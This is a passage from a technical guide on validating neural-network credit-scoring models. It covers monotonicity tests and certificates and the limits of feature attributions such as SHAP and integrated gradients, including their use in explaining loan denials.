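Suppose applicants are spread evenly over the square of possible values, and d can be fractional. The average log-odds are −3.6 + 0.8d up to d = 1, and −3.6 + 0.8d − (d − 1)²/8 after that. The slope of this curve shrinks from 0.8 to 0.05 at d = 4 but stays positive, so the network appears to pass. Yet applicants with d + v above 5, who make up 28% of the square, each have a slope of −0.2. At four missed payments, three-quarters of applicants have this falling slope. The other quarter have a slope of 0.8, which keeps the average positive at 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.05.

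The result also depends on whether the validator averages log-odds or probabilities. With probabilities, the curve peaks at about 3.7 missed payments and then dips by a tenth of a percentage point, which few people would notice on a chart.

Partial dependence also averages over combinations that may be rare. People who miss payments tend to have high utilization, but the value at four missed payments is computed as if everyone had missed four, including people who barely use their cards. An accumulated local effects plot avoids this by using, at each value of d, only applicants who have about that many missed payments. If everyone with nearly four missed payments used more than a quarter of their limit, the accumulated local effects curve would fall at the end.

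If the averaged curve falls between two values of d, the prediction must fall for at least one applicant, which is a violation. The average can rise even when the prediction falls for some applicants, so a rising curve doesn't rule out a violation.

### Individual curves

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot uses the same calculation without the averaging, so it has one line per applicant. In the example, the line rises throughout for applicants using up to a quarter of the limit. For everyone else, it rises until d + v reaches 5 and then falls. Three-quarters of the lines turn down, although the averaged curve never does.

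A gentle decline is easy to miss among thousands of lines on one chart, so it is better to have a computer find the largest drop along each line. Here the drop is 0.2 × (v − 1) on the log-odds scale for applicants above a quarter of the limit. It reaches 0.6 for applicants at the limit, which corresponds to the fall from 40% to 27% in the bottom row of the table.

ICE lines can also miss cases where a network responds in the wrong direction, because each line varies only one input and starts from a real applicant. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset on 6,172 people arrested in Florida. The task is to predict who will reoffend, and predicted risk should rise with each of four counts of past offences. The researchers trained a network with a penalty for violating this rule and picked a person for whom all four individual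 curves looked right. They then found a second record, identical except for fewer past offences, that the network rated as riskier.

Raising the second record's counts one at a time turns it into the first. Predicted risk falls overall, so it must fall on at least one step. But that step starts from a combination in between, for which nobody had drawn the curves. A validator who plots ICE lines for every applicant in the file can still miss violations at combinations between those applicants.

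### Slopes and steps at sampled applicants

A validator can calculate the gradient for each applicant in a sample and count the wrong signs instead of looking at curves. In the example, the slope for missed payments is negative in about 28% of cases in an evenly spread sample. The gradient differs from an attribution, which divides one prediction among the inputs and can give missed payments a positive share even where their slope is negative.

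The gradient can mislead in both directions when an input takes only whole numbers. For an applicant with three missed payments and v = 1.9, the slope is 0.8, but one more missed payment takes d + v well past 5 and lowers the log-odds from −1.32 to −1.42. At v = 1.5, the slope is negative between 3.5 and 4 missed payments, but the full step from three to four raises the log-odds by 0.3. The validator should therefore add one missed payment and compare the two predictions. In this network, a fourth missed payment lowers predicted risk for everyone using more than 45% of their limit.

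A sample with no violations puts an upper bound on the violation rate. Suppose the validator draws 3,000 applicants independently, tests each one, and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^3000, which is 5% when q is about 0.1%. So the validator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. At this confidence level, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of draws. For a lender that scores a million applicants a year, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 people with the wrong ranking.

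That bound holds only for the population the sample came from. Suppose one in 2,000 of a bank's current applicants has d + v above 5. A random sample of 3,000 has a 22% chance of including none of them, so the network could pass. If the bank then starts lending to people with heavily used cards, it might fail for a quarter of them.

The draws also have to be independent, so ten tests on each of 300 applicants don't count as 3,000 draws. If the developers keep retraining until a sample passes, the validator needs a new sample, because the old one has become part of the training process. Testing six directions on the same 3,000 applicants raises the bound on each to about 0.16% if the validator wants 95% confidence in all six at once.

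More draws take little computing time. Three million would lower the bound to one in a million, but few banks have three million suitable applicants, and artificial ones come from a distribution that someone made up. Because the expected direction has to hold for every applicant, a single violation is enough to fail a network, but testing a sample can never establish that it passes.

### Reading coefficients region by region

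A ReLU network is linear within any region where the same units stay on, so a validator can read its coefficients one region at a time. The example has two regions. Where d + v is below 5, the last term is zero and the coefficients are 0.8 for d and 1.2 for v. Where d + v is above 5, the formula simplifies to −1 − 0.2d + 0.2v, and the coefficient for missed payments has the wrong sign, which is as easy to see as it would be in a scorecard.

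The calculation for a deeper network is similar. The validator runs an applicant through the network and records which units are active. The validator then sets the weights of the inactive units to zero and multiplies the layers' weight matrices together, which gives one coefficient per input. These coefficients are exact for every applicant in that applicant's region.

*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a toolkit for bank models. Two of the researchers worked at Wells Fargo. The paper calls the lack of a way to judge conceptual soundness a major obstacle to using neural networks for credit risk. The team tried the method on a public dataset of home equity credit lines from the scoring company FICO and a modified version of a bank's home-lending data. In the table, AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter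 as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

| | FICO home equity data | Home-lending data |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 35 | 55 |
| Hidden layers | four of 40 units | two of 5 units |
| Regions containing training records | 7,423 | 62 |
| Regions with one record or one outcome | 98.2% | 23% |
| Regions left after merging | 1 | 3 |
| Test AUC before merging | 0.800 | 0.832 |
| Test AUC after merging | 0.805 | 0.839 |

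The home-lending network was small enough to inspect. Sudjianto and colleagues plotted the coefficients of its regions side by side and checked the most important variables. A higher credit score went with a lower probability of default, and a larger loan relative to the home's value went with a higher probability, as lenders would expect.

A larger network can have nearly one region for each training record. The FICO network's roughly 7,900 training records fell into 7,423 regions, each with its own coefficient table. A computer can check the signs in all of these tables almost instantly, but they cover only regions that contain training records. In a network like this, a new applicant will probably land in a region nobody has checked.

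Sudjianto and colleagues left regions out of their coefficient plots if they had only one record or if all their records had the same outcome, because estimates based on so little data are unreliable. That makes sense for learning about credit risk but less for testing directions, because the network still uses those regions' coefficients to score anyone who falls in them. For the FICO network, the rule would leave only about 130 regions to test.

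They reduced the number of regions by merging those with similar coefficients and fitting a new regression to each group. On the FICO data, this left a single logistic regression, which predicted slightly better than the network. This suggests the bank could have used a scorecard from the start. But the new coefficients describe the replacement model, so a validator can't use them to approve the original network.

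Merging can also create violations that the coefficients don't show. Neighboring regions of a ReLU network always meet without a jump, so if a coefficient has the right sign in every region, the whole network is monotone in that input. Separately fitted regressions may not meet, so in the three-region home-lending model, predicted risk could drop as an applicant crosses from one region to the next, even if all three coefficients have the right sign. Sudjianto and colleagues also built a small network from the merged regressions, and that version has no jumps.

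Regions without training records have to be found before they can be checked. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, also at Wells Fargo, start from one region and switch a single unit on or off. They then use linear programming to check whether any input inside the chosen range produces that combination of on and off units. If one does, they have found a neighboring region, and they repeat the process until there are no new ones. Checking the coefficient's sign in every region then determines whether the network is monotone over the range and where any violations occur.

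The amount of computation depends on how many units switch within the range. In the worst case, the number of combinations to check doubles with each unit, so 20 units could mean about a million and 40 about a trillion. The real number is often far smaller. Xu and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and 20 units that had 91 regions, and a small box of inputs touched only five of them, one of which had the wrong sign. The method is therefore practical for checking inputs close to one applicant's, but much less so for the full range of 30 or 40 inputs.

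### Searching for a violation

A validator can check whether any violation exists without visiting every region. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, use a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. They write each ReLU as two conditions, one for when the unit is on and one for when it is off. The solver then searches for two records that differ in one input and that the network ranks in the wrong order. Given enough time, it will either find such a pair in the stated range or prove that none exists.

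Sivaraman and colleagues also point out that testing each input separately is enough if the search covers every possible starting record. This resolves the COMPAS problem, where the individual curves looked right only because they all started from the same person.

The search is slow. On a network with three layers of 12 units that predicts cars' fuel consumption, finding the worst pair of records for one input took 48 minutes. Fixing one of the two records cut this to a few seconds, because the solver then only has to search along a single line. A validator could run this faster search for every applicant in a sample. It finds more violations than a gradient check because it compares each applicant's score with the scores at all other values of the input, not just the nearest ones. In the two-input example, 28% of applicants have a negative slope, but 35% are part of some violating pair.

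Sivaraman and colleagues ran this search on ordinary networks that they had tuned for accuracy on four public datasets. In a network that predicts income, 1% of test records were involved in a violation for capital gains and 20% for working hours. In a network that predicts heart disease, 88% were involved in a violation for cholesterol. None of these is a credit model, and the heart dataset is small, but the results show that accurate networks often violate directions that seem obvious. The percentages don't measure how large the violations were, so a validator who uses this method should also report the size of the worst one.

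### Proving that there is none

A certificate is a proof that a model has no violation anywhere in a stated range. The kind that takes the least computation uses the signs of the weights. If the weights along every path from an input to the output multiply to a positive number, the output can only rise with that input. But many monotone networks fail this check. In the example, utilization reaches the output by one path with a weight of +1.2 and another with −1, yet the slope of the output with respect to utilization is never below 0.2. Liu and colleagues certified one network in which 43% of the paths were negative.

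Their method looks for the lowest slope that any applicant in the range could have. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope for an input is a sum over the units that are on. Each unit gets a variable z, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For missed payments in the example, the slope is 0.8 − z, and two conditions tie z to the applicant's data:

d + v − 5 ≤ 3z

d + v − 5 ≥ −5(1 − z)

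The highest and lowest values that d + v − 5 can take are 3 and −5. The first condition rules out z = 0 when d + v is above 5, and the second rules out z = 1 when d + v is below 5. Because z must be a whole number while d and v can vary continuously, this is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good commercial solvers exist.

The lowest slope for missed payments is −0.2, so there is no certificate, and the solver returns an applicant who has that slope. For utilization, the slope is 1.2 − z and its minimum is 0.2, which proves that the network is monotone in utilization over the whole square. Narrowing the range can make a certificate possible. If v is limited to 0.9, d + v can't reach 5, so z must be 0 and the network is monotone in missed payments too. The bank would then have proof for applicants using up to 22.5% of their limit and would need another model or rule for everyone else.

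A slope certificate can be stricter than necessary when an input takes only whole-number values. For applicants using between 25% and 45% of their credit limit, the network fails the slope test, but one more missed payment never lowers their predicted risk. A validator can avoid this by having the solver compare predicted risk at consecutive whole numbers.

Liu and colleagues' certification took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer for a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Deeper networks are much harder to certify because their slopes depend on products of on/off variables from different layers, and the direct method needs an extra variable for each path. Three layers of 20 units have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 such paths, and Liu and colleagues expected that solvers would not be able to certify a network of that size within, say, an hour.

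Liu and colleagues got around this by dividing a deep network into two-layer blocks and certifying each block. A network is monotone if all its blocks are, but a monotone network can also contain blocks that aren't, and would then fail this test. They therefore trained their networks to pass block by block, and certified a loan-default model that was required to respond in a set direction to five of its 28 inputs. This doesn't help a validator who receives a finished network that wasn't trained this way. Some architectures are monotone by design and need no certificate.

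Newer methods calculate a lower bound on the minimum instead of its exact value. They take a whole box of applicants at once, work out limits on each unit's output, and use those limits to bound the next layer. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to apply this to slopes. The verification tool adds the gradient calculation to the network as extra steps, then bounds the result like any other output. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) also derives bounds on a network's slopes over a range of inputs. Both works come from control engineering, where the networks help keep machines stable or safe, but a credit validator needs the same bounds on slopes.

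If the lower bound on the slope is zero or more, the network is certified. If it is negative, there may be a violation, or the bound may just be too loose. Suppose the example had one more unit, + ReLU(d + v − 4.9). It would switch on just before the harmful unit and cancel its effect, so the slope for missed payments would never be below 0.8. A method that bounds each unit separately would still return −0.2, because it allows for the harmful unit being on while the helpful one is off. Splitting the range into smaller boxes tightens the bound but takes more computing.

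Networks with smooth activation functions allow another approach, because their slopes can't change abruptly. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) derives a limit on how fast a slope can change with the inputs. If the slope at one applicant is 0.6 and it can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, it must stay positive for everyone within 0.3 of that applicant. Enough of these neighborhoods can cover the whole range of inputs, which shows that the slope is positive throughout. This doesn't work for a ReLU network, where the slope can jump from 0.8 to −0.2 at a boundary.

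Researchers compare general verification tools in an annual competition. The organizers require standard file formats for the network and the property to be proved, and run all the tools on comparable hardware. The 2025 competition had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2026 competition, held in Lisbon.

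To test an expected direction with such tools, a validator can join two copies of the credit model into one larger network. One copy scores an applicant, the other scores the same applicant with more missed payments, and the network outputs the difference in log-odds. The tool then has to prove that this difference is never negative. The same construction works for pairwise monotonicity, including the weak form, for which Chen and Ye's slope condition isn't enough in a network with interactions. The combined network has roughly twice as many units, so the proof takes longer.

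The run times from 2020 grow quickly with network depth, but they are a poor guide to what a bank could certify now. A bank would have to time the current tools on its own network. Each certificate covers only one set of weights and one range of inputs, so the bank needs a new one whenever it retrains the model or starts accepting applicants outside that range.

### Violations at inputs no applicant has

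A solver searches the whole range it is given, much of which may contain no real applicants. It might report a violation for an impossible applicant, such as a 25-year-old with a 30-year-old credit card account. Sivaraman and colleagues started their searches from training records partly for this reason, and Xu and colleagues note that regions far from the data are often considered unreliable. A developer could reasonably object to rebuilding a model to fix violations that affect only impossible applicants.

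The validator can exclude impossible records before the search begins. Many of the rules are simple inequalities, such as account age being no greater than the holder's age, and solvers accept these as extra conditions. Both records in a pair have to be possible. For instance, if the second record adds a missed payment to a clean one, the months since the last delinquency should change too, or its fields will be inconsistent.

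Records that are possible but don't appear in the data are harder to judge. Sudjianto and Zhang list several ways to detect outliers in a bank's data, including the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a record is from the average after allowing for correlations. Suppose missed payments and utilization have a correlation of 0.7. An applicant who is two standard deviations above average on both has a squared distance of 4.7. An applicant who is two above on missed payments and two below on utilization has a squared distance of 26.7. If the data follow a normal distribution, only 1% of applicants exceed 9.2, so only the second applicant is very unusual. The violations in the example occur where both inputs are high, and one would expect to find real applicants in financial trouble there.

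Dismissing violations just because they fall beyond such a cutoff is risky. At a lender with a million applicants, a cutoff that 1% exceed would exclude 10,000 real people. The data may also be missing the records that matter. In Chen and Ye's example, no borrower in the training data had both a 30-day and a 60-day delinquency, so an outlier test could easily have flagged that combination. But any borrower with one 60-day delinquency is a single late payment away from it. The distance is more useful for deciding which violations to fix first.

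## What feature attributions say about direction

The tests in the previous section change an input and measure how the score changes. Attribution methods instead take the difference between one applicant's score and a baseline applicant's score and divide it among the inputs. The result looks much like a coefficient table, with one signed number per input. In a logistic regression, each input's share of the log-odds difference is its coefficient times the gap between the applicant's value and the baseline's. If the applicant has more missed payments than the baseline, a positive attribution for missed payments therefore means a positive coefficient. In a neural network, the same positive attribution may not mean that the score rises with missed payments.

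### Two ways to divide a score

Let x be the applicant, x′ the baseline and f the log-odds of default. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant, changing all the inputs together, and adds up each input's slope along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The baseline Shapley value, which adapts an idea from game theory, changes the inputs one at a time. Starting from the baseline, it switches each input to the applicant's value in some order and records how much the score moves when input i switches. It then averages that movement over every possible order. For n inputs:

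BSᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i switched) − f(S switched) ]

S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before i. Both methods are complete, meaning each method's attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

In the two-input network, an applicant with four missed payments who has used the whole credit limit (d = 4, v = 4) has log-odds of −1. The baseline applicant, with no missed payments and no balance, has log-odds of −6, so there are 5 units to divide between the two inputs.

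On the straight line between them, the network's last term switches on five-eighths of the way along. Before that point the slope for missed payments is 0.8, and after it the slope is −0.2. For utilization the slopes are 1.2 and 0.2. Integrated gradients therefore gives:

missed payments: 4 × (0.625 × 0.8 − 0.375 × 0.2) = +1.7

utilization: 4 × (0.625 × 1.2 + 0.375 × 0.2) = +3.3

With two inputs, the Shapley value averages over only two orders. If missed payments switch first, the log-odds rise from −6 to −2.8, a gain of 3.2. If they switch second, the log-odds rise from −1.2 to −1.0, a gain of 0.2. The average is again +1.7, which leaves +3.3 for utilization. The two methods usually give different results, but they agree here because both inputs moved the same distance and the last term is symmetric in them.

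Yet this applicant's fourth missed payment lowered the predicted probability of default from 31% to 27%. The +1.7 attribution is calculated correctly. It is positive because the model gives a higher score for four missed payments than for none. Checking the expected direction requires comparing this applicant with an otherwise identical one who has three missed payments.

Changes in the attribution don't show the direction either. With three missed payments, the Shapley values were +1.4 and +3.8. The fourth missed payment lowered the log-odds by 0.2, but the attribution to missed payments rose by 0.3, while the attribution to utilization, which hadn't changed, fell by 0.5. From this baseline, neither method gives missed payments a negative attribution for any applicant in the network's range, so checking attribution signs would not reveal the negative slope that 28% of applicants in an evenly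 spread sample have.

### The baseline can decide the sign

The same applicant gets different Shapley values from different baselines:

| Baseline | Missed payments | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, none of the limit used | +1.7 | +3.3 |
| Two missed payments, half the limit used | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Three missed payments, half the limit used | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| One missed payment, whole limit used | −0.6 | 0 |
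| Average over an evenly spread sample | +0.24 | +1.04 |

In the fourth row, the applicant and the baseline differ only in missed payments, so the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to that input. This is the same comparison that defines a violation, so a validator who chooses baselines this way is running the tests from the previous section.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) computes the kind of value shown in the last row, averaging over many baselines drawn from data. The number of input combinations doubles with each added input, so SHAP's general-purpose version estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

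LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) produces something closer to a slope. It generates artificial records around the applicant, fits a small linear model to the network's predictions for them, and reports that model's coefficients. For the applicant above, these would match the network's true slopes, −0.2 and +0.2, if the records were close enough to the applicant, but a wider spread would mix in the slopes from the other side of the bend.

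### What attributions preserve in a monotone model

Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, turned the question around. If a model already respects the expected directions, do its attributions respect them too? Chen, who had earlier defined the pairwise requirements with Ye, tested both methods against four conditions:

| If the model has | the attribution should | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
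|---|---|---|---|
| Individual monotonicity | have the right sign | always | always |
| Individual monotonicity | not fall when the input rises | can fail | always |
| Weak pairwise monotonicity | favor the more serious input when both start at zero and end equal | always | always |
| Strong pairwise monotonicity | favor the more serious input per unit | always | can fail |

The failure of integrated gradients is easiest to see with f = x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), which never falls when either input rises. Moving from (1, 1) to (3, 1) raises f from 0.50 to 0.75. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the baseline Shapley value of x₁ also rises, from 0.25 to 0.38, but its integrated-gradients attribution falls from 0.25 to 0.19. This happens because the method uses the slope along the line from the baseline to the applicant, and the two applicants have different lines. The slope for x₁ is 0.25 along the line to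 (1, 1) but only 0.0625 along the line to (3, 1), so the attribution falls even though x₁ is three times as far from its baseline.

To show how baseline Shapley can fail, Chen used the function f = log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂). The first input always counts for slightly more than the second, and both have diminishing effects, as delinquencies often do. For an applicant with four serious delinquencies (x₁) and one milder one (x₂), baseline Shapley gives attributions of 2.7 and 1.3. That is about 0.67 per serious delinquency and 1.25 per milder one, so a borrower could conclude that the milder kind does nearly twice the damage. Integrated gradients gives 3.2 and 0.7, or 0.80 and 0.72 per delinquency, which is the right order.

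These results all go from the model to the attribution. *Explaining Risks* (2025) states the first condition the same way for credit scoring, saying that if the slope is never negative, the attribution shouldn't be either. The two-input network shows that the converse is false, so an attribution with the right sign doesn't prove that the model is monotone. But if an applicant has more missed payments than the baseline and the attribution to missed payments is negative, as in the third row of the baseline table, the model must violate monotonicity in missed payments somewhere between the baseline and the applicant.

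Chen applied integrated gradients and baseline Shapley to a network trained on the Give Me Some Credit data. The network had one hidden layer of ten units and an AUC of about 80%. For a borrower with three delinquencies of 90 days or more, one of 60 to 89 days and one of 30 to 59 days, integrated gradients gave the 90-day delinquencies a smaller attribution, on average, than the 60-to-89-day one. This can't happen in a model with strong pairwise monotonicity, so Chen concluded that lenders shouldn't use the network. Baseline Shapley produced a similar pattern, but it can do so even for a sound model, so that result didn't show that the network was flawed.

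Chen then gave the borrower a second 30-day delinquency. The predicted probability of default fell by 1.5 percentage points, when it should have risen. Both methods still gave 30-day delinquencies a positive attribution. The baseline Shapley value increased, as it did in the two-input network. The integrated-gradients value decreased. That might have alerted a validator, but the value can also decrease in a monotone model.

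The attributions also produced a false alarm. Chen trained a second model with the directions built in and looked at a borrower with two 90-day delinquencies and one 60-day delinquency. Baseline Shapley attributed less per delinquency to the 90-day delinquencies than to the 60-day one, although the model ranks them correctly. A validator relying on that chart would have rejected the model because of an error in the explanation.

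Chen and Guo (2026) extended the sign guarantee to text, where inputs are words and have no slopes, in *Shapley in Context*. They used FinBERT, a language model that scores the tone of financial writing from −1 to 1. It scored a sentence about strong quarterly earnings at about 0.94 and a neutral baseline sentence at −0.04. Baseline Shapley assigned 0.95 of the difference to "strong", as a reader would expect. But the guarantee applies only if "strong" never lowers the score in any possible context, and one positive attribution can't establish that.

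### Why no cleverer reading of the numbers will work

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a broad class of models, a validator cannot judge direction better by using the size of the attribution as well as its sign. Their result covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, every input gets the attribution it would have had alone.

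A feature's attribution doesn't determine whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the score. Suppose two models take the number of missed payments as their only input. In the first, each missed payment adds 0.5 to the log-odds. In the second, the first two missed payments add 1 each and every later one subtracts 0.5. An applicant with three missed payments scores 1.5 above a clean record in both models, so every complete attribution method that uses a clean record as its baseline returns +1.5 for both. A fourth missed payment would raise the score in the first model and lower it in the second, but no rule for interpreting the attributions can reveal this difference, because they are identical.

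Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for any applicant, any input and any attribution value, provided the class of models is flexible enough for the slope to change away from the applicant's data point, as it is for ReLU networks. In the worst case, a test that uses only the attribution is no better than guessing at determining whether the score is rising or falling. They also studied average performance in a very simple class, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random. Under their conditions, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs at least a quarter of the time.

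This doesn't contradict Chen. A monotone model's output can't move in the wrong direction when a feature changes, so restricting the class to monotone models excludes the second model in the pair. The guarantee comes from that restriction, and a validator who already knows that a model is monotone doesn't need the attribution to show it.

Worst cases could be rare in practice, so the team also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, including a public set of credit applications. They trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 test records. They moved each numeric input up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted which way the output moved. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, but they also failed in many cases.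 The tabular networks were small and the credit data are old, so the exact performance may not hold for a bank's model. But the ranking makes sense, because a gradient measures the local response directly, while SHAP and integrated gradients mix it with the model's behavior far from the applicant.

Their remedy is to query the model repeatedly at inputs close to the applicant's. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 evaluations were enough to detect a meaningful response more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, given a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. A credit network can score that many records quickly.

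### When the developer wants to mislead

This section has so far assumed that the model's developer is honest. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that someone can manipulate SHAP and LIME to produce misleading explanations without changing the model's predictions. *Metabolic Saliency as KL-Divergence Estimator*, a study of financial networks, still lists this vulnerability among the weaknesses of such methods.

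This could happen because of how the Shapley value is defined. To explain one applicant, the method scores many artificial records that mix the applicant's values with the baseline's, and these records often look unrealistic. Suppose a lender adds a penalty of 1 to the log-odds of older applicants, but only when a record looks like a real application. If every mixture fails that check, the penalty appears only when the last input switches from the baseline's value to the applicant's, whichever input that is. With ten inputs, each receives a tenth of the penalty, so age gets 0.1 instead of 1.

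Changing only the age on a real application would expose the penalty, because the score would drop by the full amount. A certificate would also expose it, because the solver examines the whole deployed model, including the part that detects odd records. If the bank built the model itself, a validator can also read the code. The danger is greater with a vendor's model that the bank can query but not open.

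### Attributions as a replacement for the coefficient table

Du Toit, Schutte and Raubenheimer (2024), in *Integrating traditional and non-traditional model risk frameworks in credit scoring*, proposed using Shapley values much as validators used coefficients. Their first test sorts each variable's values into bands, averages the Shapley values in each band, and plots each average beside the band's default rate. The validator checks that the two follow a similar trend and that the trend is logical. The paper illustrates the method with hypothetical data for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

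The chart is familiar to anyone who has built a scorecard, which is an advantage in a bank. But averaging can hide violations, as it does in partial dependence curves. If the inputs are independent, the average SHAP value at each level of an input is the partial dependence curve, shifted so that its mean is zero. For the two-input network, the averages for zero to four missed payments are −1.32, −0.52, +0.16, +0.58 and +0.76. They rise at every step, so the network passes despite its violations.

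Comparing the averages with default rates also won't expose a misleading pattern like the one in the asthma case. The model learned from those defaults, so the two lines will agree anyway.

Correlated inputs also cause the same problem for attributions as for coefficients. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help the model correct another input. Suppose two standardized inputs have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, and their correlations with the outcome are 0.5 and zero. A linear regression gives them coefficients of 0.78 and −0.47. An applicant one unit above the baseline on the second input gets an attribution of −0.47 for it, even though that input alone does not predict the outcome.

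*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) explained house-price predictions by comparing pairs of houses. It measured how often the attributions had the expected sign, rather than averaging their values. The expected sign was positive for floor area and construction grade and negative for traffic noise. The pairwise methods had the highest match rates on all three features. The paper treats the match rate as a check on whether the model behaves as expected, but the rate also varied with the attribution method. A low rate could therefore come from either the model or the method, and a validator would still have to test the model directly to find out which.

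### FinRegLab's tests on lending models

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, and two researchers at Stanford's business school ran the most extensive public trial of these tools in consumer lending. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) tested products from seven companies along with open-source tools. The trial used credit-bureau records of about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012 to predict serious delinquency, bankruptcy or a written-off card debt within two years. Roughly half the records were used for training and half for testing.

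Every company had to explain the same four models: a logistic regression, a small neural network, a set of boosted decision trees and a large neural network. The last two used all 652 inputs. Nobody knows the true explanation of such a model, so the researchers tested the tools by comparison. They took the inputs that a tool had identified as driving a prediction, changed them in a favorable direction, and measured how far the predicted probability of default fell. Then they compared that drop with the effect of changing randomly chosen inputs, or inputs closely correlated with the ones identified.

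Some tools clearly beat both comparisons, for individual denials and for the model as a whole. Others did no better than inputs picked at random. No tool was best at everything, and the gap between good and bad tools was wider on the complex models. These results are decent evidence that a well-chosen tool can find inputs that matter, but weaker evidence about direction. An input can pass because a favorable change lowers predicted risk for most applicants, even if the same change raises risk for some.

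The better tools also tended to give similar results, particularly once Blattner and Spiess grouped related inputs. On a complex model, two tools might differ on whether 30-, 60- or 90-day mortgage delinquencies drove a decision but both attribute it to mortgage delinquency. That may be good enough for explaining a denial, but it isn't for checking pairwise monotonicity, because grouping removes the distinction between a 60-day and a 30-day delinquency that the validator needs to test.

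FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy analysis that drew on working groups of more than 75 experts, concluded that some of these techniques give reliable information about key aspects of a model. But it reported that the experts were still debating whether that information is close enough to what lenders can learn about traditional models.

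### Reasons for a denial

Feature attribution was built to explain single decisions, so its defenders can fairly object that critics are testing it on a different task. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, American lenders must explain such decisions by stating the principal reasons when they turn down an applicant. The official interpretation requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the CFPB withdrew its circulars on denials by complex algorithms in 2025, but that the duty survived the withdrawal and the 2026 amendments to Regulation B.

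A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, and the rules don't require any particular method of choosing reasons. The official interpretation gives, as one example, finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who barely passed. Measuring a neural network's attributions relative to an approved applicant is a natural extension of this method.

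*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at Wells Fargo, presents such a procedure. It groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand, computes baseline Shapley values for the log-odds, and reports the factors with the largest contributions. The researchers demonstrated it on a monotone neural network, so the sign guarantee applies. If missed payments appear as a reason and the applicant has more of them than the approved reference, fewer missed payments could not have made the score worse.

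The two-input network offers no such assurance. Suppose the lender declines anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. The applicant with four missed payments and a fully used limit is at 26.9%, so the lender declines the application. Measured against a clean record, the reasons for the decline are utilization and missed payments. Both are accurate, since with no missed payments the applicant would be at 23.1% and pass. But with one, two or three missed payments, the prediction would be higher than it is with four. The notice would explain the decision fairly without showing this violation.

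The choice of reference also affects the notice. If the lender uses an approved applicant with three missed payments and half the limit drawn, also at 23.1%, the attribution to missed payments becomes negative and utilization is the only reason left. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval line, because the notice is supposed to show applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, though its published illustration uses a strong profile, with each input at its favorable 75th percentile.

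Even with a good reference, the largest attributions may not be the most useful reasons. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 each to credit history and utilization, so a notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

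Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of method open, and the regulation doesn't settle it.

### Using attributions to decide what to test

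Attributions can still save a validator work. With 652 inputs, proving every expected direction may take more solver time than the bank has, and attributions give a reasonable order for the checks. Any attribution with the wrong sign also lets the validator find a violation directly. For baseline Shapley, at least one of the comparisons in the average must go in the wrong direction, so the validator only has to look through those comparisons.

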